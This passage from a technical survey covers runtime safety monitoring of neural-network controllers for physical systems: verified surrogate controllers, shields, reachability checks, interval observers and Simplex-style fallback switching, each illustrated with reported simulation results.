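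Disagreement with the surrogate is therefore a poor measure of danger. If the monitor can predict the plant's next state, it doesn't need to compare the network's commands with the surrogate's, and the surrogate is useful mainly for its proven invariant set and as the fallback controller.

The next-state check needs both of these. With the weak motor described earlier, whose push is limited to 0.3, the largest invariant set is |x| ≤ 1, so the correct check is |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.9. In general, the monitor must test whether the next state is in a set from which the fallback controller is proven to keep the plant safe, not just whether that state is itself safe.

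The next-state check also uses up the whole safety margin, which makes it more sensitive to errors in the plant model. If the tilt actually grows by a factor of 1.25 per step instead of 1.2, then from x = 1 the check can accept a command that takes the pole to 2.05, while the fixed threshold allows at most 1.55. Engineers who know that the factor may be as high as 1.25 can make the check sound again by lowering the limit from 1.9 to 1.8. The two thresholds need no plant model at run time, but they still depend on the model used in the offline proof.

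### A verified program as a shield

Researchers often use the word *shield* for a monitor that replaces a dangerous command with a safe one. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* reports tests of such a shield on 15 simulated plants. The shield works like the next-state check, but uses a proved invariant set instead of the fixed limit.

The surrogate in these tests is a short program and not a neural network. For one inverted pendulum, the entire program is the formula

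u = -12.05 × angle - 5.87 × angular velocity.

To find the two numbers, the tool changes them slightly at random, simulates the pendulum, and moves towards values that bring the program's commands closer to the network's, with a large penalty for unsafe states. It then looks for a polynomial barrier certificate. If the tool can't prove a single formula safe from all starting states, it finds others for the remaining states and combines them into one program. A pendulum that had to stay within 23 degrees of upright needed three formulas, each with its own invariant set.

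The neural controllers had two or three hidden layers, with 440 to 1,200 neurons in total. Each controller ran 1,000 times for 5,000 steps each time, or 5 million decisions per plant. On seven of the plants, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. The table shows the other eight. Overhead is the extra running time due to the shield, and the last two columns give the average number of steps before the plant settles.

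| Plant (state variables) | Failed runs without shield | Interventions | Overhead | Steps to settle, network with shield | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter (2) | 182 | 185 | 6.41% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum (2) | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Pole on a cart (4) | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car (4) | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
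| Lane keeping (4) | 36 | 64 | 8.65% | 375.3 | 643.5 |
| Four-car platoon (8) | 8 | 8 | 3.17% | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Eight-car platoon (16) | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter (18) | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The shield prevented every failure. It intervened in about 1.9 percent of decisions on the oscillator and in less than 0.04 percent on each of the other plants. Across all 15 plants, the overhead ranged from 2.03 to 21.31 percent. The program alone took longer to settle than the shielded network on every plant, and almost three times as long for the pole on a cart. This is the best evidence so far for running a large network for speed alongside a simple verified program for safety.

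A high number of interventions can have different causes. In the eight-car platoon, every intervention occurred in an unsafe state. After each correction, the network issued another unsafe command, so the shield intervened several times in a row. On the oscillator, only 74 percent of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision, and the rest, roughly 24,000, were false alarms. The researchers attribute these to the search's penalty for unsafe states, which made the program favour safety over resemblance to the network.

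The size of the invariant set also affects the number of interventions. A higher-degree polynomial can describe a larger set, which lets the shield accept more commands, but the polynomial takes longer to evaluate. For the self-driving car, raising the degree from 4 to 8 reduced interventions from 128,851 to 123,671 but increased the overhead from 6.97 to 26.85 percent. For the eight-car platoon, the tool found no suitable polynomial of degree 8 within two hours.

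These counts are hard to reconcile with the main results. The experiments in the main table also used polynomials of degree up to 4, but the table lists only 236 interventions for the self-driving car. The pendulum has 65 interventions in one table and 40,542 in the other, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The very low intervention rates may therefore depend on details of the setup that a reader can't check. In a separate test, a pendulum had to stay within 30 degrees of upright, and the shield intervened 414 times in 5 million decisions. Without the shield, that pendulum entered the unsafe region 41 times.

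The shield can also adapt a controller to a changed plant. When the researchers made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, the existing network failed 77 times in 1,000 runs. The tool built a new shield in 581 seconds, and the new shield prevented the failures with 8,748 interventions. Training a network of that size took at least 1,500 seconds.

All these results come from simulation, and the guarantee covers a simplified model of each plant. The model assumes the rate of change stays constant during each 0.01-second step, which the researchers acknowledge can be inaccurate for strongly nonlinear plants. The published run-time rule also checks only one predicted state. If disturbances are possible, the rule needs a margin like the 0.1 that the pole check allows for wind.

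### Shielding only where the proof is missing

A shield doesn't have to check commands in situations where an offline proof already shows that they are acceptable. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) applies this idea to robots that act on camera images and spoken-style instructions. A large pretrained network summarizes the image and the instruction in 12 to 128 numbers. A small network with two layers of 32 neurons takes this summary and a few safety measurements, such as distances from a laser scanner, and chooses the robot's action. The small network isn't a copy of the large one, and every command must pass through it to reach the motors.

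Before deployment, a tool called ε-ProVe searches for regions of the small network's input space where the network never chooses a forbidden action, regardless of the summary's contents. Driving forward when the scanner detects an obstacle close ahead, for example, might be forbidden. During operation, the shield allows every action the network chooses in a certified region. Elsewhere, it checks each action and replaces it if it is forbidden. The table shows the simulation results as percentages.

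| Task | Certified share of inputs | Actions replaced | Violations without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test arena | 99.4 | 0.09 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Indoor robot, custom network | 78.9 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 73.1 | 71.3 |
| Indoor robot, off-the-shelf network | 91.2 | 1.13 | 2.7 | 80.1 | 68.2 |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7 | 0.74 | 1.6 | 89.6 | 87.2 |

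With the shield on, there were no violations in any task. The indoor robot with the off-the-shelf network lost almost 12 percentage points of success, though Corsi and colleagues describe the loss of performance as small. The shield replaced only about one in 90 of that robot's actions, so a low override rate doesn't guarantee a small loss. One replaced action at the wrong moment can ruin an entire run. That robot also had about nine times as many overrides as the other indoor robot, despite its larger certified region. The number of overrides depends on how often the robot enters the uncertified region and what it does there.

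They also tested a version of the indoor system on a real wheeled robot. The robot had no collisions in 18 trials with the shield, while its collision rate without the shield was 27.8 percent. The success rate was 61.1 percent either way. The shield was active in 7.8 percent of steps. The difference in collisions is encouraging, but 18 trials are few. A robot that collides in 15 percent of trials on average would still have about a one in 20 chance of completing 18 without a collision.

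The certificate is also weaker than the word suggests. In the simulated tasks, the target for ε-ProVe is 99.99 percent confidence that at most 0.5 percent of the certified region is unsafe. The shield doesn't check actions in that region, so any error there becomes a missed alarm. The 0.5 percent is a share of the region's volume, but a robot doesn't visit all inputs equally often. To account for this, the paper bounds the violation rate by multiplying the 0.5 percent by the certified share of inputs and by the highest density of visits relative to uniform sampling. If 80 percent of the inputs are certified and the robot visits some of them up to 100 times as densely, the bound is 40 percent, which is too high to be useful. The rules also cover only single actions, so engineers need to show separately that a robot following them won't collide.

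For a surrogate, the practical use of this work is probably to save computation. If the acceptance rule takes a lot of computation, engineers can prove offline that it would pass in certain regions and run it only outside them. But they can prove this only for a network small enough to analyze, so the large controller's command would first have to go through a small verified network.

### Computing reachable sets during operation

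An offline proof can't account for an obstacle that nobody knew about. In *Case Study*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by running a reachability tool while a simulated robot moved. The robot, a small wheeled Turtlebot, learned to make a left turn in an empty area and then had to make it with obstacles in random places. Every 0.2 seconds, the tool POLAR-Express (a successor to POLAR) computed all the positions the robot could reach over the next few control steps. If this set overlapped an obstacle, a separate obstacle-avoidance controller took over.

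The prediction has to be accurate enough to be useful and fast enough to arrive on time. POLAR-Express computes a tighter set with higher-degree polynomials, but takes longer. On a laptop, a 10-step prediction met the 0.2-second limit only with polynomials of degree 3 or lower. Yang and colleagues averaged the times over 10 runs, so individual checks could still have been late.

Looking further ahead also had disadvantages. The obstacle-avoidance controller was in charge 27 percent of the time with a 10-step prediction and 32 percent with a 30-step prediction. With the longer prediction, the monitor reacted to more distant obstacles and the over-approximation had more steps to grow, so some of the earlier takeovers were probably unnecessary. Each computation also took longer, so the robot checked its path less often.

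The neural controller had only two layers of 64 neurons, so POLAR-Express could analyze it directly. Analyzing a large controller this way would take far too long. Engineers could instead compute the surrogate's reachable set, widening the surrogate's commands by the discrepancy bound at each step, but the Turtlebot study did not try this. The study also assumed that the obstacle-avoidance controller was safe.

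### Checking a certificate during operation

Verifying a safety certificate over the whole state space can take too much computation. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, verify it only over the region that the plant may be about to enter. Their certificate is a ReLU network that serves as a barrier function. At each step, their monitor computes a cone that contains every state the plant could reach within a chosen time, given the limits on its commands. If the cone contains no unsafe state, the monitor does nothing. Otherwise it finds the certificate's boundary inside the cone and checks the certificate's conditions there, one linear piece of the network at a time. If a condition fails, the fallback controller takes over.

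The monitor must look far enough ahead to allow for its own computing time and the time the fallback controller needs to act. Suppose it observes the plant every ε seconds and the fallback controller needs h seconds. A check that starts at time t may finish as late as t + ε, and its result must remain valid until the next one arrives, which may be as late as t + 2ε. The fallback controller still needs h seconds after that, so each check must cover the next 2ε + h seconds and finish in less than ε. If ε is 0.1 seconds and h is 3 seconds, the monitor must look 3.2 seconds ahead and finish each check in less than 0.1 seconds.

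The test case was a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. On average, the check took less than 16 milliseconds per step, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead. For certificates with 2 to 16 layers, the averages for different horizons were between 2.5 and 10.4 milliseconds. Offline verification of the whole certificate took 50 seconds for the smallest network and timed out after two hours for one with eight layers of 16 neurons.

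The monitor raised more warnings when it looked further ahead. For a certificate that had failed offline verification, it raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A warning means that the certificate was wrong somewhere within the satellite's possible reach, not necessarily that the satellite was heading for an accident, so some of the warnings may have been false alarms.

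This check is faster than the Turtlebot's partly because it uses only the limits on the controller's commands and doesn't analyze the controller itself, so the controller's size makes no difference. But the predicted set is much larger. A motor that can push by 2.4 in either direction could tip an upright pole past 2 in one step, so the cone would always contain unsafe states and the monitor would always have to check the certificate.

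It is less clear what a successful check proves. The published conditions include the controller's command, but the paper doesn't explain how the monitor evaluates them using only the command limits. If it checks only whether some permitted command would satisfy them, success shows that a safe command exists, but the monitor must still test the one the large controller issued. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that checks take longer near the certificate's boundary, and that a fallback controller may react too late if the plant is close to leaving the certified region. Their soundness proof requires every check to finish on time, but their timing figures are averages.

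If the surrogate's offline proof is complete, the next-state check is simpler and needs only one prediction. Checking a certificate during operation makes more sense when the offline proof did not finish or the plant's limits change during use.

### Noisy sensors and interval observers

So far we have assumed that the pole monitor receives the exact tilt. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1, the predicted next state can be wrong by up to 0.12, and the limit in the next-state check has to drop from 1.9 to 1.78. The lower limit causes no false alarms on the healthy large controller, whose command cancels the measured tilt completely. The fixed threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.83, so its false alarms begin at a measured tilt of 1.66 instead of 1.8.

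Many plants also have state variables that no sensor measures. An *interval observer* handles both problems by computing a lower and an upper limit for each variable. It runs two versions of the plant's equations, one for each limit, and corrects them with every new measurement. Xiang (2021), in *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems*, designed one for plants with a neural network in the loop.

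The observer also needs limits on the network's output. Xiang obtains them from two auxiliary networks that treat positive and negative weights separately. Suppose a neuron computes 2a - 3b before its activation function, with a between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1. The lower limit uses the smallest a and the largest b, which gives -1. The upper limit uses the largest a and the smallest b, which gives 4. Repeating this layer by layer takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once, so it is feasible even for a large controller. If the network reads only measured values, its input is known, and calculating the observer's correction factors doesn't depend on the network.

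Such limits are crude, as the earlier pole calculations showed, but here they don't necessarily grow from step to step. The correction factors have to meet a condition that keeps the gap between the two limits bounded, and the measurements add new information at every step. In a 100-second simulation of adaptive cruise control, the limits always contained the true positions, speeds and accelerations of both cars. Xiang's design doesn't allow for disturbances or measurement noise.

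Lan (2023), in *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems*, adds noise and disturbances and predicts limits on the next state. If the whole predicted interval is in the safe set, the next state is safe. If part of it is outside, the state may be unsafe or the interval may just be too wide. Lan treats this result as undecided but still raises an alert, after which a car could brake. A monitor that has to guarantee safety must then reject the command, so a wide interval leads to more false alarms.

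The predicted interval can also reveal a broken sensor. Suppose the observer's estimate of the pole's tilt is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the large controller commands -0.6. Allowing for wind, the next tilt must be between -0.22 and 0.22, and the next reading between -0.32 and 0.32. A reading of 0.5 then means the sensor is faulty or the plant isn't behaving as the model predicts. A sensor that reads 0.15 too high would usually go undetected, because most of its readings would still be inside the interval. Lan points out this limitation and suggests adding a method that estimates the fault itself.

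The cruise-control test of this observer assumed errors of at most 0.001 in every measurement, which is a millimetre if positions are in metres. Real distance sensors are much less accurate, so the intervals would be wider. Lan's observer also requires known limits on the disturbances, and a gust that exceeds them can put the true state outside the computed interval.

### Inputs outside the proved range

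The pole should never leave |x| ≤ 2 if the monitor works and all its assumptions hold, because each accepted command keeps the next state inside that range. A tilt of 2.3 therefore means that an assumption has failed, such as the limit on the wind or the accuracy of the model. The program in the shielding tests aborts if the state is outside all of its invariant sets, which reveals the failure but leaves a falling pole without the command it still needs.

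One remedy is to verify the surrogate over a region larger than the safe set. This is easy for the pole, since the same calculation shows that the surrogate brings a tilt of 3 back to at most 1.6. At a tilt of 2.3, the pole has violated the safety requirement, but the monitor still has a command proven to bring it back, provided the wind is back within its normal limits.

Forcing an out-of-range physical measurement into the proved range does not make the proof apply to the real system. If the monitor changes a reading of 2.3 to 2.0, the surrogate receives an input that the proof covers, but the pole is still at 2.3. Corsi and colleagues do limit the large network's summary to between -1 and 1, but this is valid because the summary is an internal signal and their proof covers every value in that range.

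The large controller may issue a strange command when a camera image is unlike any in its training data. A monitor that checks commands against position and speed can reject the dangerous ones without recognizing that the image is unusual. Lan cites a monitoring system for taxiing aircraft that tracks both the aircraft's position on the runway and how the network behaves compared with its training data. The monitor's measurements should come from sensors other than the large controller's camera. If both rely on the same camera, one misleading image can produce a dangerous command and also make it look safe.

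## Taking over and handing control back

When the monitor rejects a command, the fallback controller must supply another from the plant's current state. The takeover is valid only if that state is in the set from which engineers have proved the fallback controller safe. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, call this set the *recoverable region*. For the pole, it is |x| ≤ 2 when the surrogate is the fallback controller.

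### Switching in time

If the monitor blocks the large controller's faulty command at x = 1.05, the surrogate brings the pole to between 0.425 and 0.625. If the monitor reacts one step late, the motor carries out the faulty command, and the pole is near 2.76 when the surrogate takes over. The pole is then outside the safe set, and the proof for |x| ≤ 2 doesn't cover it. The surrogate would still bring this pole back because the motor is strong. The weak motor, which can push no harder than 0.3, would leave the pole at about 3.0 even at full effort, and the pole would keep falling.

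A monitor that looks only at the current state will make this mistake, because 1.05 is well inside the recoverable region. To avoid it, a monitor must either predict where the command leads, as the next-state check does, or switch early enough to allow for the worst possible command. To switch early, engineers shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the state can move in one step, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes as a common technique. With the weak motor, the recoverable region is |x| ≤ 1, and the worst command and gust together take the tilt from x to 1.2x + 0.4. The fallback controller must therefore take over once the tilt exceeds 0.5.

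If the fallback controller's command takes one more step to reach the motor, this threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.083. With two more steps, even an upright pole could leave the recoverable region before the command arrives, so no threshold works. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, has a general rule for delay. A decision module that runs every Δ seconds must check that the robot will stay safe for the next 2Δ seconds under any command. The check covers 2Δ because a problem that arises just after one check can go undetected for up to Δ, and the safe controller may need another Δ to act.

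Checking the actual command lowers the limit much less. Suppose the strong motor receives each command one step late. The monitor can use the command already on its way to predict the state on which the new command will act, with an error of at most 0.1 from the wind. This error has the same effect as a sensor error of 0.1, so the limit in the next-state check again falls from 1.9 to 1.78. The surrogate must also act on the predicted state. If it used the old reading, a pole that had just moved from 0.5 to 2 would get a command of -0.35 instead of -1.4 and could reach 2.15. The closed-loop proof must therefore include the delay too.

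In real systems, the delay can take up almost the whole control period. The pendulum of Nesti and colleagues needs a command every 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 measurements, sending the state to the neural network and getting a command back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. Since a later measurement could easily exceed 4, their monitor also checks that the network's output is fresh. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built a decision module for a mobile robot. It takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. The worst case is less than a tenth of the robot's control period but would be too slow for the pendulum.

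Nesti and colleagues left out the one-step prediction, partly to save time. Their monitor computes an instability index, which is 0 when the pendulum is upright and 1 at the edge of an ellipsoid that approximates the recoverable region, and switches to the safe controller when the index reaches 1. They acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction, because one bad command could make the pendulum unrecoverable. This never happened in their experiments, and they describe the ellipsoid as much smaller than the true recoverable region. When they sampled the ellipsoid's boundary with the model's parameters varied by 5 percent, they found no state from which the safe controller failed. This is reasonable evidence for one pendulum with a very short control period, but such a monitor would miss the pole's fault at x = 1.05.

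### Choosing the fallback controller

Stopping is usually the easiest fallback to prove safe. In one simulation by Phan and colleagues, a rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and can brake at 1.6 m/s². Its braking distance is 0.2 metres at full speed and 0.05 metres at half speed. It must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, plus 0.01 metres to allow for gaps between its sensors. A state is therefore recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away at full speed, or 0.26 metres at half speed.

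Nesti and colleagues tested a real rover that slows down in stages. It can reach about 3 m/s and measures distances with a laser scanner every 100 milliseconds. As an obstacle gets closer, the fallback controller caps the speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stops the rover. They set the distances for these steps by experiment because the wheels slip on the corridor floor. The rover avoided a wall that it approached at close to full speed, and it triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds when someone threw a cardboard box in front of it.

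They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, which normally stay below 1 m/s. The rover still finished its 20-metre course, and the caps sometimes limited its speed. But they had shrunk the side safety zones to avoid needless stops in a two-metre-wide corridor, and had justified this by the network's 1 m/s limit. The attack removed that limit, so one run without a collision doesn't show that the side zones are large enough at 2 m/s.

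Some plants have no safe way to stop. A pole falls if the motor does nothing, and a car that stops in fast traffic creates a new danger. Another of Phan and colleagues' examples is an artificial pancreas that delivers insulin to a diabetic patient. Its fallback controller switches the pump off, which is the most the device can do to prevent low blood sugar, since it can't remove insulin it has already delivered. But blood sugar will eventually rise too high if the pump stays off, and their definition of a recoverable state covers only the lower limit.

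A simple controller designed separately can keep such a plant running. For linear plants, standard methods produce a controller and a matching recoverable region together. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) reports that no direct method exists for nonlinear plants or constraints. A verified surrogate is most useful for these plants. The paper also presents an arrangement that needs no advance proof for the fallback controller. This arrangement extends the large controller's command into a sequence of commands, which the monitor checks during operation. A surrogate whose closed-loop proof had failed could be used this way, but every step would require more computation.

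The main argument for using the surrogate is that it behaves much like the controller it replaces. This helps most when the large controller crashes or misses a deadline. At x = 0.5, a healthy large controller would command -0.6 and the surrogate commands -0.35, so the pole continues towards upright with little change. The similarity is less useful after a dangerous command, because the fallback controller then has to do something different. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller doesn't have to match the advanced controller's functions.

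If the two controllers behave differently, a takeover can jolt the plant. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes mixing their commands with weights that change gradually. The mix needs its own safety check. At x = 1.05, an equal mix of the faulty command and the surrogate's is +0.38, which takes the pole to about 1.64, a position that is safe but further from upright. With three-quarters of the weight on the faulty command, the pole reaches 2.20. Jäger and colleagues also warn that conflicting commands can cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, an equal mix drives straight into it.

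### Faults the surrogate may share

The main argument against the surrogate is that it learned from the controller it is supposed to replace, so both may fail in the same situation. Identical backup computers have the same problem, because a software error in one is an error in all of them. *GURU* (2026) cites nuclear plant operating experience in which such errors are the dominant common-cause concern for digital control systems, and names diverse designs as the established defence. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives a similar warning about learned components and suggests using different algorithms or sensors. A surrogate has fewer neurons and different weights than the controller, but it is far from an independent design.

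A closed-loop proof deals with the most worrying shared faults. If the plant, wind and sensors behave as the proof assumes, a surrogate proved safe over |x| ≤ 2 has no fault, copied or otherwise, that can take the pole out of this set. The surrogate is then as safe against this kind of fault as a separately designed controller with the same proof.

The surrogate may still have copied faults that don't violate the safety requirement. Suppose the large controller lets the pole settle at 1.5 instead of upright, and the surrogate has learned to do the same. The pole stays in the safe set and the proof succeeds, but switching to the surrogate doesn't correct the tilt, whereas switching to a separately designed controller probably would.

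Other shared faults don't come from distillation. If the tilt sensor sticks at zero, the large controller and the surrogate both command zero, the next-state check passes, and the pole falls. A separately designed controller would fail the same way if it used that sensor, so a second sensor helps more here than a second design. Nesti and colleagues kept the camera out of their rover's safe controller, but the neural network steers by the same laser distances as the safe controller, so a laser fault could corrupt the input to both.

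The plant model can also be a shared weakness if engineers use the same equations to train the large controller and to prove the surrogate safe. A shared computer is another weakness. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that the safety controller and decision module must run correctly. Running the surrogate and the monitor in an isolated part of the chip, as Nesti and colleagues did with their safety functions, keeps a crash of the large network from stopping them too.

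### Handing control back

The monitor described so far checks each command separately, so the large controller regains control as soon as one of its commands passes. This is safe for the pole, but it can cause repeated switching. For example, after a push to 1.95, the fixed threshold raises a false alarm, and the surrogate's slower correction can leave the pole in the faulty band, where the monitor must intervene again.

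The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which means that the large controller must meet a stricter condition to regain control than to keep it. If it can return only when |x| ≤ 0.5, the surrogate stays in charge for two or three steps after the push and takes the pole past the faulty band. SOTER similarly waits until the robot is in a smaller "safer" set before returning control. On the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues return control when the instability index falls below 0.1, a value they chose by experiment. Because the index grows with the square of the distance, this is about 32 percent of the way from upright to the edge of the ellipsoid. In the run they show, a push leads the neural network towards instability, the safe controller steadies the pendulum, and the network resumes control.

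Engineers can also set a *minimum dwell time*, which is the shortest time the fallback controller stays in control. For the pole, three steps is a suitable value, because the reachability proof shows that the surrogate brings any tilt in the safe set to within 0.425 by then. The large controller must not have a minimum dwell time, because the monitor must be able to interrupt it at any step.

Dwell time can affect stability as well as motor wear. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a plant unstable if engineers don't manage the switching properly. Jäger and colleagues describe the minimum dwell time as a way to let the energy of one switch die down before the next. *SL1-Simplex* (2020), a design for controlling the speed of self-driving cars, needs longer dwell times because every switch changes the target speed abruptly. A switch also fails if the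 car is outside the next controller's safe region at the time of the switch.

A plant can also stay safe without ever finishing its task. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) identifies endless alternation between two controllers as one cause and presents two designs that prevent it. For example, a large controller might head for a blocked lane each time it regains control, so that the car brakes, backs off and tries again indefinitely. Limiting the number of takeovers would break the cycle, and a person would then decide whether to re-enable the large controller. Nesti and colleagues require a person's approval after every full stop of the rover. According to Phan and colleagues, the original Simplex designs required it after every takeover.

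### Retraining after a takeover

Returning control makes more sense if the large controller is less likely to repeat its mistake. The Neural Simplex Architecture retrains the large controller while the fallback controller is in charge. The large controller keeps proposing commands, but the plant does not carry them out. Instead, a simulation predicts where each command would have led. Commands that the monitor would reject get a large penalty, and the others get a reward that depends on performance.

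In the rover example, the large controller regains control when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, whereas it needs 0.41 metres to keep control at full speed. The larger distance guarantees that the fallback controller won't have to take over again for at least four steps. For the artificial pancreas, the monitor instead simulates the large controller for ten steps and returns control if the monitor would accept every command.

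The rover's neural network has two layers of 64 neurons. Phan and colleagues ran the whole system from 10,000 random starting states, and the fallback controller took over in 456 of the runs. It controlled the rover for 70,974 steps, an average of about 16 seconds per affected run. Each of these steps produced one retraining update. They then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting states, ending a run when the monitor would have rejected a command. The table compares retraining with continuing the original training.

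| Network tested alone | Runs ended by a rejection | Runs out of time | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| After about 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| After 71,000 more updates of initial training | 108 | 224 | 668 |
| After 3 million more updates of initial training | 78 | 43 | 879 |

Retraining was far more efficient, probably because it concentrated on the situations that had caused trouble. But the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the rover may have partly learned that one layout. The monitor is still necessary because eight runs in 1,000 ended with a rejection.

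For the artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues deliberately used a poorly trained network. The fallback controller took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. The network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. The paper reports 61 retraining updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 takeovers, because every step under the fallback controller should produce an update. Starting with a poorly trained network also makes the improvement look larger than it would for a well-trained one.

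The penalty was essential in a separate pendulum test. When the fallback controller's safe command replaced each rejected command in the training data, the finished networks issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. When the training data kept the rejected command with a penalty, none of them did. A network that trains behind a monitor may never learn from its mistakes if the rejected commands are left out of its training data.

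Retraining the large controller also makes any earlier bound on its discrepancy from the surrogate out of date. The surrogate's closed-loop proof and the next-state check are still valid because neither depends on the large controller's weights.

### Switching among several verified controllers

A plant can have more than one fallback controller. *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2020) computes an invariant set for each of several controllers and combines these sets into one larger safe region. At every step, the system may use any controller whose own invariant set contains the current state. That controller keeps the plant inside its set, so at least one safe choice remains at the next step. This holds however often the system switches, so this scheme needs no minimum dwell time for safety.

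A neural network learns which of the safe choices uses the least energy, and a guard rule replaces any unsafe choice with a randomly selected safe one. Wang and colleagues tested this on an oscillator with two neural controllers and on adaptive cruise control with one neural and one classical controller. They ran simulations from 500 starting states in each case.

| Controller choice | Oscillator: safe runs | Oscillator: energy | Cruise control: safe runs | Cruise control: energy |
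|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned switching with guard rule | 100% | 127.8 | 100% | 835.7 |
| First controller only | 86.4% | 130.1 | 97.4% | 854.8 |
| Second controller only | 95.6% | 164.1 | 99.0% | 997.5 |
| Random switching | 92.0% | 383.8 | 99.6% | 1,085.5 |

The single controllers look worse than they are, because some runs started outside the controllers' invariant sets. Switching saves only about 2 percent more energy than the better single controller. On the oscillator, random switching used more than twice as much energy as either controller alone, so frequent switching can waste energy even where it is safe. When Wang and colleagues doubled the disturbances, exceeding what the proof allows, all runs with learned switching stayed safe. With four times the disturbances, 99.2 percent of the oscillator runs and 99.6 percent of the cruise-control runs stayed safe.

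The same rule could combine a surrogate with a separately designed controller, using both as fallbacks. The monitor would accept a command from the large controller if every possible next state lay in at least one of the two fallbacks' invariant sets. After a rejection, it would hand control to whichever fallback's set contained the current state. This would allow more commands than either fallback alone, and the separately designed controller could take over in some states where the surrogate has no proof. However, the sets are hard to compute. One set for the oscillator, which has only two state variables, took about two hours, and Wang and colleagues say their method struggles with high-dimensional plants.

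Jäger and colleagues also switch among several fallback controllers, but they compute safe regions in advance for different operating conditions and assemble the relevant ones while the robot moves. They tested the method in simulation and on a real robot, where it kept a neural controller trained by imitation within safe limits.

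## Choosing the surrogate's size: verifiability against control performance

The pole surrogate u = -0.7x holds the pole within 0.2 of upright, while the large controller holds it within 0.1. The surrogate acts only when the monitor switches to it, and ordinary gusts never trigger the fixed-threshold monitor, so the complete system also stays within 0.1. If a false alarm near upright switched control to the surrogate for three steps, the pole could drift to about 0.19.

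### Four quantities to measure

Engineers who ask how small a surrogate can be need to measure four things separately:

- The surrogate's own control performance is how well it runs the plant alone. It matters during takeovers.
- Its fidelity is how closely its commands match the large controller's. It matters when engineers bound the discrepancy or when the monitor compares commands.
- Its verification cost is the time and memory that the closed-loop proof takes, including failed attempts.
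- The performance of the whole system is how well the plant does with the large controller, the monitor and the surrogate all running.

Control performance and the number of false alarms can change even if the surrogate's size stays the same. The second pole surrogate, u = -0.9x, also needs only two neurons and is just as easy to verify. But it holds the pole within 0.14, and it matches the large controller more closely, so the monitor avoids false alarms.

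A smaller surrogate is usually easier to verify but may fit the large controller less well, because its output has fewer flat pieces. Suppose a single straight piece misses an evenly curved control rule by up to 0.8. Two pieces miss it by up to 0.2 and four by up to 0.05, because the error falls with the square of the pieces' length. If the proof holds for discrepancies up to 0.3, two pieces are enough, and using four mostly adds verification work. Improving accuracy takes a larger increase in pieces when there are more state variables. Halving the error takes roughly twice as many pieces for two variables, four times as many for four, and 64 times as many for twelve.

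A surrogate that imitates the large controller poorly causes more false alarms if the monitor compares their commands, but it can still work well with the next-state check if its invariant set is large.

Engineers have to measure the whole system's performance directly, because averaging the two controllers' scores, weighted by their time in control, can give a badly wrong estimate. The indoor robot's success rate fell by almost 12 percentage points when its shield replaced only one action in 90.

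### What small controllers can lose

A small controller can match a large one on average and still behave much worse in some runs. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard trained large networks to swing up and balance a pendulum and a pole on a cart. They distilled each network into short formulas and into a smaller network with one hidden layer, which had 10 neurons for the pendulum and 25 for the cart. They then adjusted the small controllers to score better on the task itself.

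They tested each controller in the simulator used for training and in slightly different versions that use other rules to compute the next state from the current one. Changing the rule should hardly affect a good controller, since no real pendulum follows any of these rules exactly. They also used an evolutionary search to look for the starting states that led to the worst runs. The table gives scores for the pendulum, calculated with a formula from an earlier paper, where 0 is perfect.

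| Controller | Average, training simulator (200 steps) | Average, changed rule (200 steps) | Worst run found, changed rule (1,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network | -149 | -138 | -401 |
| 10 neurons | -157 | -304 | -747 |
| Published formula | -150 | -703 | -5,391 |

The three controllers look equally good in the training simulator, but under the changed rule the formula leaves some pendulums swinging forever. Cyranka and colleagues call a run that never gets close to the target a persistent solution, and they used interval arithmetic to prove that many such runs exist and are not caused by rounding errors. One of their own formulas scored -9,870 in its worst run even in the training simulator.

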